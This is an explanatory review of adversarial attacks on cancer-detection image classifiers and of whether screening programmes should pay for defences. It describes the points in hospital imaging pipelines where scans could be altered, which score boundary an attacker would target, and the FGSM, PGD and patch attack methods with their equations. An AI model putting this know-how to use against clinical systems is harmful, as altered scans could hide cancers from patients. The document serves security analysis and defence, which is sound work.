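# Adversarial Attacks on Medical Imaging Classifiers: Robustness of Cancer Detection Models When Attacks Are Rare

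## What cancer-detection classifiers do and how they can be attacked

A cancer-detection classifier is a program that takes a medical image (a mammogram, a CT scan, a photograph of a mole, a slide of stained tissue) and returns a score for how likely it is to show cancer. An adversarial attack deliberately alters the image so that the score is wrong. These attacks succeed almost every time in the laboratory, but there are few or no published accounts of anyone attacking a real patient's scan this way. Hospitals, device makers and regulators therefore have to decide how much to spend on defending against attacks that clearly work but may not be happening. The answer depends largely on how the software is used in the clinic and on the kind of alteration.

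### From the scanner to the report

When a woman attends a routine breast screening, the mammography machine records the X-rays that pass through the breast as a grid of brightness values. It saves the grid as a file in DICOM, the standard format for storing medical images and sending them between machines. The file's header holds her name, her identifier, the date and the exposure settings. The machine sends the file over the hospital network to the PACS (picture archiving and communication system), which stores and serves the hospital's images. Typically, the PACS or a router beside it forwards a copy to the classifier, which may run on a server in the building or in a vendor's cloud. The classifier returns a score and often marks on the image. A radiologist views the mammogram at a workstation, usually with the classifier's output available, and writes the report that determines whether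 the woman comes back for more tests.

An attacker could alter an image on the scanner's computer, on the network, in the archive, or in the copy sent to the classifier. If the image is altered in the archive or earlier, both the classifier and the radiologist receive the altered version. If only the classifier's copy is altered, the radiologist still sees the true image. An intruder could also change the classifier's score on its way back instead of the image, which is ordinary data tampering and requires no knowledge of machine learning. *Robust Detection of Directional Adversarial Attacks in Deep Neural Networks* (Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska, 2026) cites earlier work for the claim that over 90% of healthcare institutions use a picture archiving and communication system (PACS) and that many of these systems lack modern security features.

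### From pixels to a score, and from a score to a call

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks. The software first crops and resizes the image and rescales its brightness values. It then slides a small grid of weights across the image, multiplying and summing at each position, and applies a simple non-linear function to the results. This produces a map of where a local pattern occurs. Further layers repeat the process on these maps, gradually turning raw pixel intensities into more complex features (Borra, Dey and colleagues, 2026, *Explainability and Trust in Deep Learning for Cancer Imaging*). For a two-way question such as "malignant or not", the last layer typically reduces these features to one number, z, and converts it to a value between 0 and 1 with the sigmoid function, s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). A tissue slide can contain billions of pixels, so the software cuts it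 into patches and pools the results.

Training adjusts a classifier's weights until its scores fit a set of labelled images, without a programmer specifying what a tumour looks like. The classifier can use any pattern that improves the fit, including patterns with no medical meaning, so its performance can drop even without an attack. Borra and colleagues cite a study of 5,478 prostate MRI examinations from 13 European centres, in which models trained on images from one manufacturer's scanners or one protocol lost an average of 0.05 in AUC (a measure of accuracy explained below) on images from another.

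To turn a score into a decision, someone has to choose a threshold above which the software flags the image. The table gives invented counts for 10,000 screened women, with cancer somewhat more common than in real screening to keep the numbers round.

| | Software flags | Software clears | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| No cancer | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased cases that the software flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of healthy cases that it clears, here 9,702 of 9,900, or 98%. Even so, only 80 of the 278 flagged women have cancer, because healthy women far outnumber those with the disease. Lowering the threshold would catch some of the 20 missed cancers but cause more false alarms.

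The right threshold depends on the classifier's purpose and the capacity for follow-up. A Swedish study summarised in RSNA's *AI Could Provide 'Early Alert' for Breast Cancer 6 Years in Advance* (2026) reported results for three commercial systems at 90% specificity, which means flagging one healthy woman in ten. At that setting, the systems flagged up to 39.3% of the women who were diagnosed with cancer two years later.

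AUC, which does not depend on a threshold, is the probability that the model scores a random diseased case above a random healthy one. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening*, Yao and Chae (2026) discuss a Norwegian study in which a commercial system reached an AUC of 0.93 on 30,724 examinations.

All of these measures are calculated on images that, as far as anyone knows, nobody has tampered with. They describe how often the software errs on cases that arise naturally. An attacker chooses a case and searches for an alteration that moves its score across the threshold, and a high AUC does not mean that such an alteration is hard to find.

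### What the software is for

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps a public list of the AI-enabled medical devices it has authorised. According to IntuitionLabs, a vendor whose blog tracks the list, it had 1,614 entries at its latest update, on 4 September 2026. *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices* (Mesko, 2026) counts 1,230 of them in radiology, about 76%. An older total of roughly 1,450 still circulates, and appeared in June in the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026).

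The FDA cautions that its list isn't comprehensive, and plenty of radiology software has nothing to do with cancer. Authorisation also doesn't mean that hospitals use the product, as GigHz's *Three in Four FDA Authorizations of AI Medical Devices Were in Radiology* (2026) points out. Its count of entries up to December 2025 has only nine devices under pathology, so classifiers for tissue slides are rare on the American list, although they are common in research papers.

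The harm a wrong output can do depends on how the clinic uses it. The risk is lowest when software marks lesions on a scan that a radiologist would read anyway. For example, qCT Lung helps physicians find and describe lung nodules between 4 and 30 mm across, according to the company's release *Qure.ai Adds Two FDA Clearances* (2026). If an attack suppresses a mark, the radiologist can still find the nodule on the scan, but a physician who has come to rely on the marks may look less carefully at unmarked areas.

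Other software sorts the worklist, where a wrong output mainly causes delay. At a hospital for low-income patients, Chung and colleagues at the University of California, San Francisco, ran a model called Mirai on screening mammograms as they came in. They offered women in the top tenth of predicted risk an immediate reading, and a same-day work-up if the reading called for one. HealthDay's *AI Risk Stratification Can ID High-Risk Women From Screening Mammograms* (2026) reports that the model flagged 525 of 4,145 mammograms, and that the women who accepted the offer waited 99% less time for their results. If an attacker had pushed a woman's score down, she would have gone back to the ordinary queue. The delay would be a real harm if she had cancer, but a radiologist would still have read her mammogram. For triage software on abdominal CT, a2z Radiology AI (2026) likewise states that trained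 specialists remain responsible for reviewing the full images.

Sorting mammograms by score matters more when the score determines how many radiologists read each one. In many European screening programmes, two radiologists independently read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial, which Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, randomly assigned 105,934 women to either that standard or a workflow with AI. In the AI arm, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings. According to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*, one radiologist read the mammograms scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10.

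The trial's main measure was interval cancers, meaning cancers that screening missed and that were found before the next round or within two years of the last one. HealthDay (2026) reports rates of 1.55 per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial set out to show that the AI workflow was no worse, and it did, but describing the difference as a 12% reduction goes further than that. An attacker would target the boundary between scores of 9 and 10. Pushing a malignant mammogram below 10 removes the second reader, and probably the marks as well, leaving one radiologist who has just received a reassuring score.

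Software can also replace the second reader. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) describes a British trial of this with 700,000 women at 30 sites. If the software wrongly classifies a cancer as benign, one of two independent chances to catch it is lost. If the software wrongly classifies a mammogram as malignant and the human reader does not, screening programmes normally send the case to a further reader or a panel. A French study that Yao and Chae discuss used software in a smaller role, as a safety net that rereads mammograms classified as normal or benign. If an attack keeps that software from flagging a cancer, the woman is in about the same position as she would have been without it.

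Attacks are most dangerous where software makes decisions without a clinician's review. The Norwegian researchers propose something close to this, in which software reads every examination first and only the high-risk ones go to a radiologist. In their retrospective data, the scheme cut human reading by about 70% and missed 2.7% of the cancers that screening had found. If a programme ran this way, one altered score could end a woman's screening round without any human check.

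It remains a proposal. In *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models*, Joel, Avesta and colleagues (2023) mention in passing that regulators have already approved deep-learning imaging systems for diagnosis "without clinician input", but the makers of the products above all describe software that assists a physician. For now, the realistic worst case in breast screening is probably that an attack compromises one of the two readers.

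### The kinds of attack

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a model give a wrong output. The best-studied type is produced by a pixel-noise attack, which flips the classifier's answer by changing many pixels by amounts too small to see. The attacker computes these changes from how the classifier's score responds to each pixel. Random noise of the same strength has very little effect.

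The perturbation budget, written ε, caps the change to any pixel as a fraction of the intensity scale. If x is the original image and x′ the altered one, then |x′ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every pixel i. If black is 0 and white is 1, a budget of 0.004 is about one grey level out of 256. Joel and colleagues attacked their own mammogram classifier with that budget, and its accuracy fell from 76.4% to 23.9%.

In content tampering, the attacker instead adds or removes visible signs of disease, for instance by painting a convincing nodule into a lung scan or replacing a mass with normal-looking tissue, so that the image misleads both people and models. The change is meant to be seen and believed, so it is not limited to one grey level.

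Attackers also differ in what they know. A white-box attack uses the model's internal parameters, while a black-box attack works without them, often by building adversarial examples against a substitute model, since such examples tend to fool other models too. An adaptive attack is designed to get around the specific defence in use, so trying a defence only against attackers who don't know about it is a weak test. One common defence is adversarial training, in which developers train the model on both attacked and clean images. Joel and colleagues used equal numbers of each in every batch.

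Data poisoning corrupts the training data so that the finished model misbehaves, sometimes only when a chosen trigger appears in the image. In membership inference, an attacker uses a model's outputs to work out whether a given person's record was in the training set, without altering the data or the model.

The term "targeted attack" has different meanings in machine learning and in ordinary speech. Machine-learning researchers use it for an attack that aims at one particular wrong answer, such as "benign" for a malignant tumour. We call this a class-targeted attack; Malatyński and Jaworek-Korjakowska call it "directional" and contrast it with attacks that only degrade a model's performance. A hospital's security officer is more likely to take the term to mean an attack on a chosen person's scan, which we call a patient-targeted attack.

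An attacker can target a particular diagnosis without targeting a particular patient, and vice versa. Someone who made a clinic's software clear every mammogram for a week would be running a class-targeted attack with no particular patient in mind. Someone who wanted to discredit a hospital might corrupt one well-known person's result without caring which wrong diagnosis came out. Steering a model to a chosen diagnosis requires knowledge of the model or of a good substitute, while reaching a chosen patient requires access to that person's file at the right moment. Steering a model successfully in the laboratory is therefore no evidence that anyone can reach a chosen patient.

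The machine-learning sense of "targeted" also distinguishes almost nothing when there are only two classes. The only wrong answer for a malignant image is "benign", so every successful attack on that image is class-targeted whether or not the attacker chose that answer. The distinction matters more for software that sorts skin lesions into several diagnoses, some harmless and some not.

### A misread image and a false image

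Suppose a mammogram shows a 12 mm mass. The classifier flags scans that score above 0.5, and it gives this one 0.91. An attacker then adds pixel noise that lowers the score to 0.08, so the classifier misses the mass, although any radiologist who opens the file can still see it.

Now suppose that the attacker removes the mass instead. The score again drops to 0.08, but this time the model has read the picture correctly: there is no mass in it. The picture is wrong about the woman. A classifier that no amount of pixel noise could move would still clear her, and so, quite possibly, would a careful radiologist. (Swapping the names on two women's files has the same effect without touching a pixel.)

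Making the classifier more robust, as most of the technical literature uses the word, therefore addresses only pixel noise, which causes the classifier to misread the image. Protecting against content tampering, which makes the image itself false, requires other measures, such as proof that the file hasn't changed since it left the scanner, or evidence from outside the file. A radiologist who looks at the image is a strong, independent check against pixel noise, but tampered content misleads the radiologist too, unless the attacker altered only the copy that went to the classifier.

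Content tampering also differs from pixel noise alone in that a fake tumour added to an image is more likely to be discovered than the removal of a real one. A fake tumour leads to further imaging and perhaps a biopsy, which examine the actual breast and so have a fair chance of exposing the fraud, though the patient goes through a frightening and invasive few weeks. If an attacker removes a real tumour from the image, no further tests follow, and the next chance to find it may be the next screening round or the day the patient notices a lump.

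## Whether rare attacks justify the cost of robustness

Defences such as adversarial training usually make a classifier a little less accurate on ordinary images. A screening programme that adopts one will miss some extra cancers every year, whether or not anyone attacks it. In return, the defence prevents some of the harm that attackers would otherwise do. It pays if:

(attacks expected × share it stops × harm of each) > (diagnoses lost through lower accuracy × harm of each) + running cost

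"Attacks expected" means attacks that would otherwise have given a patient the wrong result. Nobody has good figures for most of these terms, but trying different values shows which terms matter.

### A worked example

Suppose a programme performs 1,000,000 screening examinations a year and 5 in every 1,000 show cancer. That rate is realistic. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026) describes a Swiss programme in which two radiologists read every mammogram and found 5.07 cancers per 1,000. If a defence lowered the classifier's sensitivity by half a percentage point, the programme would miss 25 more of its 5,000 cancers a year. If a miss caused by an attack is as grave as any other, then even ignoring the cost of running the defence, it has to prevent more than 25 such misses a year, or one per 40,000 examinations, to be worthwhile.

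The loss of accuracy could also mean more false alarms for healthy women. A drop of half a percentage point in specificity would add 4,975 a year. Each does far less harm than a missed cancer, but together they would take up a lot of clinic time.

*You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (Raff, Benaroch and Farris, 2025) gives a general version of this calculation. Let A be the ordinary model's accuracy, z the accuracy lost by making it robust, and p the share of predictions that are attacks. If all errors do equal harm, the ordinary model's error rate is (1 − p)(1 − A) + p and the robust model's is 1 − A + z. These are equal when Ap = z. If the ordinary model is 95% accurate and 1% of its predictions are attacks, a robust replacement must be at least 94.05% accurate to be worth building.

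The A is there because an attack does no extra damage if the model would have misclassified the case anyway. If the classifier in the screening example normally finds 80% of cancers, about 31 attacks on scans of women with cancer would cause 25 additional misses.

The equation also overstates the benefit of the defence by assuming that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds and none succeeds against the robust one. Raff and colleagues cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time. If attacks succeed at that rate and the defence stops half of the successful ones, the break-even figure rises from 31 attacks a year to about 190.

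They also estimate that training a robust model takes 100 to more than 1,000 times the usual computation. To justify this, Ap has to exceed z by some margin. If Ap is smaller than z, the robust model makes more errors overall despite the extra computation. They recommend against robust models for most companies, except where an attack does much more harm than an ordinary error, where someone has already stolen the model or its data, or where users have a copy they can reverse-engineer. A classifier installed on a hospital's own server is closer to that last situation than one in a vendor's cloud.

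There is so little published evidence of attacks that one per 40,000 examinations would be a high rate. Raff and colleagues suggest auditing random predictions to put an upper bound on the attack rate, p. If auditors check n scans and find no tampering, they can be 95% confident that p is below about 3/n. Showing that p is below one in 40,000 would therefore require checking about 120,000 scans and finding no tampering.

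### Changing the assumptions

Some defences do not reduce accuracy. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues, in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (Science, 2019), suggest storing a hash of each image at the moment of capture. A hash is a short code computed from the file, and changing even one pixel changes the code, so a later mismatch shows that someone has altered the image. Because hashing causes no missed diagnoses, the programme only has to weigh its running cost against the misses it prevents. If hashing cost 10 cents per examination and the programme would pay $50,000 to avoid one missed cancer (both figures are invented), preventing two misses a year would cover the cost of hashing a million examinations a year.

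A hash also detects tampering with an image after capture, which a more robust classifier can't do. The 10-cent figure is uncertain because hospitals need systems that can compute, store and compare hashes securely. In an earlier preprint, *Adversarial Attacks Against Medical Deep Learning Systems*, Finlayson, Kohane and colleagues (2018) called elaborate image verification throughout the pipeline extremely costly and difficult to implement.

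A second reader who catches some of the classifier's errors reduces the harm from both attacks and lower accuracy. She probably catches a larger share of the errors caused by attacks, which raises the break-even number of attacks. The cancers that a slightly weaker classifier misses are mostly those near its threshold, and many of them will be faint enough that people have trouble seeing them too, whereas pixel noise can make the classifier miss a mass that any radiologist would see. Suppose she catches half of the faint cancers and 80% of the masses hidden by noise. The defence then leads to 12.5 more missed cancers a year, and attackers would have to fool the classifier more than 62 times a year, or once per 16,000 examinations, to do as much harm.

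An intruder who altered every scan at one site would change this comparison much more. At a site that screens 24,000 women a year, 120 would have cancer, and a classifier with 80% sensitivity would normally flag 96 of them. If the attack lasted all year and nobody else found those 96 cancers, one such intrusion about every four years, anywhere in the programme, would do as much harm as the defence. If staff caught each intrusion within a month, it would add only 8 misses, and it would take more than three intrusions a year to match the harm from the defence. A record with no intrusions is also less reassuring when harm comes in large, rare batches. If year-long intrusions struck at random once every four years on average, a programme would have an almost even chance of going three years without one starting.

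How quickly staff noticed an attack would depend on what they monitored. In *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026) describe running Google's mammography software at 12 London sites without letting it affect care. After about two weeks they checked its recall rate, the share of women it would have called back for more tests. It was 11.3% at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, well above target. An attack that cleared everyone would be just as noticeable, because the recall rate would fall to zero. Monitoring that rate probably wouldn't reveal an attack on a handful of women, because rates varied substantially from week to week and cancers make up only a small part of recalls.

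The last variation drops the assumption that all victims count equally. If an attacker chose someone whose illness would have wide consequences, such as a head of government, the total harm might be many times that of an ordinary missed cancer. If it were 25 times as great, preventing one such attack a year would balance the 25 cancers that the defence would cause the classifier to miss. A health service that values every patient equally would reject this weighting. It could also avoid those missed cancers by giving the few people at special risk an additional human reading and leaving everyone else's classifier unchanged.

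### Why a quiet record may not last

All of these figures are calculated as if attacks occurred at some natural rate, as equipment faults do. Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues point out that crafted noise has a "near-zero probability of occurring by chance". A trial of 100,000 mammograms could include no such input, so a classifier's error rate in the trial puts no upper limit on how often it will fail once someone searches for inputs that cause errors.

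Attackers also choose their timing and targets. They can wait until a hospital is short of staff, or pick cases in which a wrong answer would not seem surprising. Doctors often can't say for certain whether a photographed mole is benign, and Finlayson and colleagues note that someone who slightly altered only borderline cases would be hard to catch by reviewing the images.

Attack frequency also depends on how easy attacks are. The 2018 preprint explains how pixel noise could become attractive to people who don't need it now. Someone who wants a false diagnosis on file can currently submit another patient's image. But medical images are often as distinctive as fingerprints, so software could learn to reject images from the wrong person. Pixel noise would pass that check because it leaves the patient's identifying features intact. If hospitals and insurers block the simpler methods, determined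 cheats may turn to more sophisticated ones, and the historical attack rate would then be a poor predictor of future attacks.

Hospitals replace software slowly, so a vulnerable classifier might stay in use for years after someone began to exploit it. This weakens the case for waiting until the first attacks to act. Finlayson and colleagues report in the preprint that most hospitals in 2013 still coded diagnoses with the ninth edition of the International Classification of Diseases, which dates from 1978, although the tenth had come out in 1990. By one estimate, the conversion cost major health centres up to $20 million each and took as long as 15 years.

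Slow replacement is probably the strongest reason to act early, but it doesn't favour every kind of defence. A hospital will be as slow to remove a bad defence as it is to remove a vulnerable classifier. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts 18 proposed defences that later tests showed to be weaker than their inventors had reported. A hospital that had built one of them into its systems would have continued to lose accuracy in return for little protection. Slow replacement is a better argument for measures that don't depend on predicting the attack, such as hashes, access logs and contracts that let the vendor update the model quickly.

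### The case for waiting

Finlayson, Bowers and colleagues base the case for waiting on the history of the internet. In 1984, Saltzer and his co-authors argued that designers should leave many problems to users at the end points of a network instead of solving them in advance inside it. This keeps the network simple and flexible, and lets people solve problems once they understand them. Jonathan Zittrain, who co-wrote the Science article, calls this the "procrastination principle". For medical classifiers, it would mean letting hospitals and manufacturers find out which attacks people attempt before committing to a defence. Regulators who acted too soon might commit everyone to a mistaken view of the threat and to rules that are hard to change.

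The authors don't treat the principle as decisive, and they recommend some early steps, including the hash. But they warn that keeping algorithms out of clinics until they are resilient "might do more harm than good", because adequate resilience is not imminent.

Recent screening results give an idea of how much harm a delay could do. In a simulation on past NHS mammograms, Kelly and colleagues found that replacing the second human reader with software raised detection from 8.5–8.7 cancers per 1,000 women to 10.2, or at least 1,500 more cancers detected per million women. Attacks would have to cause a missed cancer in roughly one examination in 670 to outweigh a year's delay. The simulation may well overstate the benefit, because it credits the software with cancers that surfaced only later, and further tests might not have found all of them at the time. The MASAI trial's smaller difference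 in interval cancers, if it was real, comes to 210 per million women, still about eight times the 25 cancers in the worked example.

This is a strong argument against banning vulnerable classifiers from screening, but it is much less useful for deciding whether a programme should add a defence to a classifier it already uses.

### Whether attackers would bother

Security researchers have complained for years that machine-learning papers study attacks that real attackers wouldn't choose. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real product or service where an attacker would need a change indistinguishable from the original, and found no compelling example. Someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over. Gilmer and colleagues also doubted the value of a stop-sign classifier that resists tiny perturbations but does worse on ordinary signs.

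Medical imaging fits the papers' assumptions better than road signs do, because an attacker has to work with a particular patient's scan and a radiologist will probably look at it. But the radiologist has no untouched copy for comparison, only earlier scans at best. The altered scan just has to look genuine, so the attacker has little reason to limit changes to one grey level. Gilmer and colleagues discuss a similar choice at a guarded entrance with face recognition, where an intruder would prefer a disguise that fools both the guard and the camera to glasses that fool only the camera. Content tampering is the medical equivalent of the disguise.

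*Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues from industry experience that attackers use simple tactics, and that security staff have therefore not made defences against adversarial attacks a priority. A gradient measures how a model's score responds to each part of the input, and most laboratory attacks compute it. The team's conference slides describe phishing pages that had left a commercial detector uncertain. Most of the pages were unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the others used decades-old tricks. The team attributes this to attackers taking the easiest route to their goal, but admits that it can't yet prove that real attackers never compute gradients.

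Raff and colleagues argue that in hospitals, altering a cancer image undetected takes considerably more effort than altering the patient's medical record, which achieves the same result. This is a good reason to expect few attacks on images, though it isn't conclusive. Anyone who reopens the scan can see that it contradicts a falsified record, unless the attacker has altered the scan too. An attacker who expected a second opinion might therefore think the extra work worthwhile.

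Later work has not settled the dispute. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023) surveyed 271 practitioners and found that all the kinds of attack it examined could apply to systems in use, but that researchers often assume attackers have more information than they would in practice. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) makes the same criticism of research on software that detects network intrusions, and says most defences in that field require a lot of resources for little benefit. Part of its argument doesn't apply to medical imaging. The features of network traffic depend on one another, which makes it hard to turn a computed perturbation into working traffic, whereas each pixel in an image file can take any value in its range regardless of the others.

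### When an "attack" corrects a mistake

The comparison so far assumes that stopping an attack is always good, which Slee (2019) disputes in *Workarounds and Medical Machine Learning*. People who work with automated systems often use what he calls workarounds, which are inputs designed to make a system correct a mistake. His example is Ontario welfare caseworkers, who learned to enter clients' details in ways that made the scoring software's decisions match their own judgement of what clients needed. Researchers can easily tell a workaround from an adversarial example in the laboratory, because they know the right answer for each case. In a clinic the right answer may be unknown, and then the data cannot show whether a doctor is cheating or overruling a bad rule.

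Slee concludes that storing hashes would block workarounds along with attacks, reducing doctors to supervised data entry and protecting insurers from challenge. His objection is strongest for billing codes and insurance approvals, where software can deny treatment that a doctor thinks is necessary. It is weaker for cancer screening, because a radiologist who disagrees with the classifier can say so in her report without altering the mammogram. A hash taken at capture would also leave some workarounds open, such as a dermatologist photographing a mole from another angle before the program computes the hash.

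He doesn't favour waiting, either. If hospitals install classifiers now and put off the cost of supervising them, he argues, the software will look cheaper than it is, and the comparison with human diagnosis will be biased towards the vendor. A programme can accept the procrastination principle and still address this concern by including an estimate of future security costs in the original decision to buy.

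### Failures that need no attacker

Classifiers also fail when nobody is attacking them, and fixing those failures takes staff and money that could otherwise go to defending against attacks. Blum and colleagues ran commercial software on 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three models of scanner. With a single threshold, the software flagged 90.5% of the cancers on both the Siemens and the GE machines but only 65.7% on the Philips machines. According to the developer, the training images came mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic devices. A separate threshold for the Philips machines raised their sensitivity to 77.1%.

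Only 35 of the cancers were on Philips images, so the gap is quite uncertain (the 95% confidence interval for the 65.7% runs from 47.8% to 80.9%). The simulation also tested the software alone, and radiologists had found most of the cancers it missed. Still, in a programme with 5,000 cancers a year, a gap of 24.8 points would mean the software missed 1,240 more cancers, about 50 times the loss from reduced accuracy in the worked example.

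The high recall rates in London also had an ordinary cause. Kelly and colleagues had set the software's threshold using images from around 2016, and by 2023 both the images and the women attending screening had changed. In their retrospective data, the software recalled 10.9% of women imaged on a newer Hologic scanner and 6.3% of those imaged on an older one. Concern about such differences prompted *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings That May Affect the Output* (Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues, 2026), which checked how machines across the United Kingdom acquire and process images.

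Programmes should probably deal with these failures first, because they are already happening and adjusting a threshold costs far less than retraining a model. But these failures tend to show up in routine statistics if someone looks, whereas a few deliberately altered scans may not. Programmes will therefore still have to decide how to handle attacks, even after calibrating every scanner.

### What the evidence has to supply

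To make that decision, it helps to break the benefit of a defence into quantities that researchers can study separately:

misses prevented = attempts × chance of access × success rate × chance that no clinician notices × share the defence stops

Because the terms multiply, their product can be small even when one of them is large. Suppose an attack fools the classifier 95% of the time, but only one attempt in ten reaches a scan and clinicians overlook 30% of the resulting errors. Fewer than 3% of attempts then lead to a missed cancer, so it would take about 880 attempts a year to cause 25 misses. If only one attempt in a hundred reached a scan, it would take about 8,800.

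Laboratory experiments can measure how often attacks succeed, reader studies can measure how often clinicians notice them, and tests of hospital networks can measure how likely attackers are to gain access. Trials of defences can measure the share of attacks they stop, how much they reduce accuracy, and how much they cost. The number of attempts is the hardest to establish, because a tumour that someone has removed from a scan may later look like an ordinary missed cancer. A programme can measure the loss of accuracy before buying a defence by running the defended classifier on past mammograms. If the defence makes the classifier miss 2 extra cancers per million examinations instead of 25, the programme needs much less evidence of attacks to justify buying it.

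## Laboratory attacks that change pixels imperceptibly

Researchers have probably measured the success rate more often than any other term in that product. An attacker who has a typical research classifier's parameters can make it misclassify nearly every image. Attackers without the parameters have overturned anywhere from under a fifth to almost all of a model's correct answers, depending largely on how closely their substitute model resembles the real one.

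### How invisible changes add up

The simplest classifier is a linear score. It multiplies the brightness of each pixel, xᵢ, by a weight, wᵢ, and adds up the results with a constant, b:

z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

A positive z means "malignant". Many networks take images of 224 by 224 pixels, so let n be 50,176. Suppose the weights average 0.005 in absolute value, some positive and some negative. A perturbation budget of ε = 0.02 lets an attacker change each pixel by about five grey levels out of 256.

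To push the score down as far as possible, the attacker darkens every pixel that has a positive weight by 0.02 and brightens every pixel that has a negative weight by the same amount. An average pixel then lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.005, or 0.0001. That is negligible, but all the pixels push in the same direction, and together they lower the score by

0.02 × 50,176 × 0.005 ≈ 5.0

Random noise of the same size brightens or darkens each pixel by 0.02 without regard to its weight, so most of the effects cancel. What remains typically grows with the square root of the number of pixels, which is 224:

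0.02 × √50,176 × 0.005 ≈ 0.02

Suppose a malignant mammogram starts with a score of +2.5. The sigmoid function turns this into a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−2.5)), or 92%. Random noise moves the score to perhaps 2.48 or 2.52, and the probability stays at about 92%. The crafted change moves the score to −2.5, and the probability of cancer falls to 8%. A budget of just over 0.01 would have been enough to take the score below zero.

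The crafted change is 224 times as strong as the random one, a ratio equal to the square root of the number of pixels. An image with four times as many pixels would double that ratio.

Real networks are nonlinear, but for small enough changes most behave almost like a linear model with different weights around each image. In a 2018 preprint summarising earlier work, Finlayson and colleagues attribute adversarial examples to this near-linearity. They add that overfitting and incomplete training aren't the cause, so a classifier's vulnerability isn't evidence that its developers did a poor job.

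### Finding the change for a real network

The attack uses the gradient in place of the weights. An attacker who has the model's parameters can compute the gradient with the same method developers use in training, but uses it to adjust the pixels instead of the model.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient once and moves every pixel by the full ε. For a linear score, no attack within the budget can do better. In a real network the gradient changes as the image changes, so one large step may go astray. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many smaller steps and recalculates the gradient after each:

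xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sgn(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

- xᵗ is the image after t steps.
- L is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's answer gets further from the correct label, y. The classifier's parameters are θ.
- ∇ₓL is the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter.
- sgn keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel moves by the same amount however little it matters on its own.
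- α is the size of one step. (Finlayson and colleagues write ε for this as well as for the budget, but they are normally separate settings.)
- Π is the projection, which returns any pixel that has strayed more than ε from its original value to the edge of the permitted range.

With ε = 0.02 and α = 0.005, a pixel that starts at 0.500 and gets brighter at every step reaches 0.520 after four steps. A fifth step would take it to 0.525, so the projection returns it to 0.520. The attack increases the loss, and the "descent" in its name refers to the loss with its sign reversed. To make a model with several classes predict a particular wrong label, the attacker instead decreases the loss computed for that label.

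Testing a classifier only with single-step attacks can make it look more robust than it is. In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness and Clinical Safety of Quantized Hierarchical Transformers*, Hasan, Alghamdi and Nayeem (2026) tested a compressed network that detects malaria in microscope images. It held up against single-step attacks, but PGD, a multi-step attack, reduced its accuracy from 97.90% to zero. They also cite a lung CT classifier whose accuracy fell from 98.91% to 4.00% under PGD.

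### The 2018 experiment

Much of the later medical work builds on the experiment in Finlayson and colleagues' preprint. They built three classifiers modelled on well-known published systems: one to detect diabetic eye disease serious enough to need a referral, one to detect collapsed lungs in chest X-rays, and one to detect melanoma in magnified photographs of moles. Each started as ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network, already trained on ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then trained each classifier further on public medical images, holding back 12% to 15% of the data for testing.

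They attacked every test image with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.02, always aiming at the wrong answer. For the black-box version, they computed the noise on a separately trained ResNet-50 and applied it to the original. They also tried pasting a visible patch onto the image. The table gives accuracy, with AUC in brackets.

| | Eye disease | Collapsed lung | Melanoma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 91.0% (0.910) | 94.9% (0.937) | 87.6% (0.858) |
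| Pixel noise, white-box | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Pixel noise, black-box | 0.01% (0.002) | 15.1% (0.014) | 37.9% (0.071) |
| Crafted patch, white-box | 0.3% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) | 0% (0.000) |
| Crafted patch, black-box | 3.9% (0.000) | 9.7% (0.004) | 1.37% (0.000) |
| Ordinary patch (control) | 78.5% (0.828) | 92.1% (0.539) | 67.5% (0.482) |

An AUC near zero is worse than guessing. The attack pushed diseased images towards "healthy" and healthy ones towards "diseased", so the classifier ranked almost every pair of cases backwards. Its average confidence on white-box attacked images was 100.0%, higher than on clean ones, so its confidence did not reveal the attack.

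The black-box results are more relevant to an attacker without access to the model's parameters, and they vary more. Some of the images misclassified under attack would have been misclassified anyway. If the attack never corrected a mistake, which is likely given its aim, it overturned about 57% of the correct answers on melanoma, 84% on collapsed lungs and practically all on eye disease. Melanoma, the only cancer task, was therefore the hardest to attack without the parameters. The melanoma classifier also performed worst of the three on clean images, so it may not be typical of better classifiers.

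The patch works differently from pixel noise. The attacker doesn't hide it, and one pattern has to work on many images. Finlayson and colleagues chose the patch p̂ that best satisfied

p̂ = argmaxₚ E[ log P(ŷ | A(p, X, L, T)) ]

where A pastes patch p onto image X at location L with rotation and scaling T, and P is the probability that the classifier then gives to the wanted label, ŷ. The expectation, E, averages over images, locations and transformations, so the finished patch doesn't depend on any one picture.

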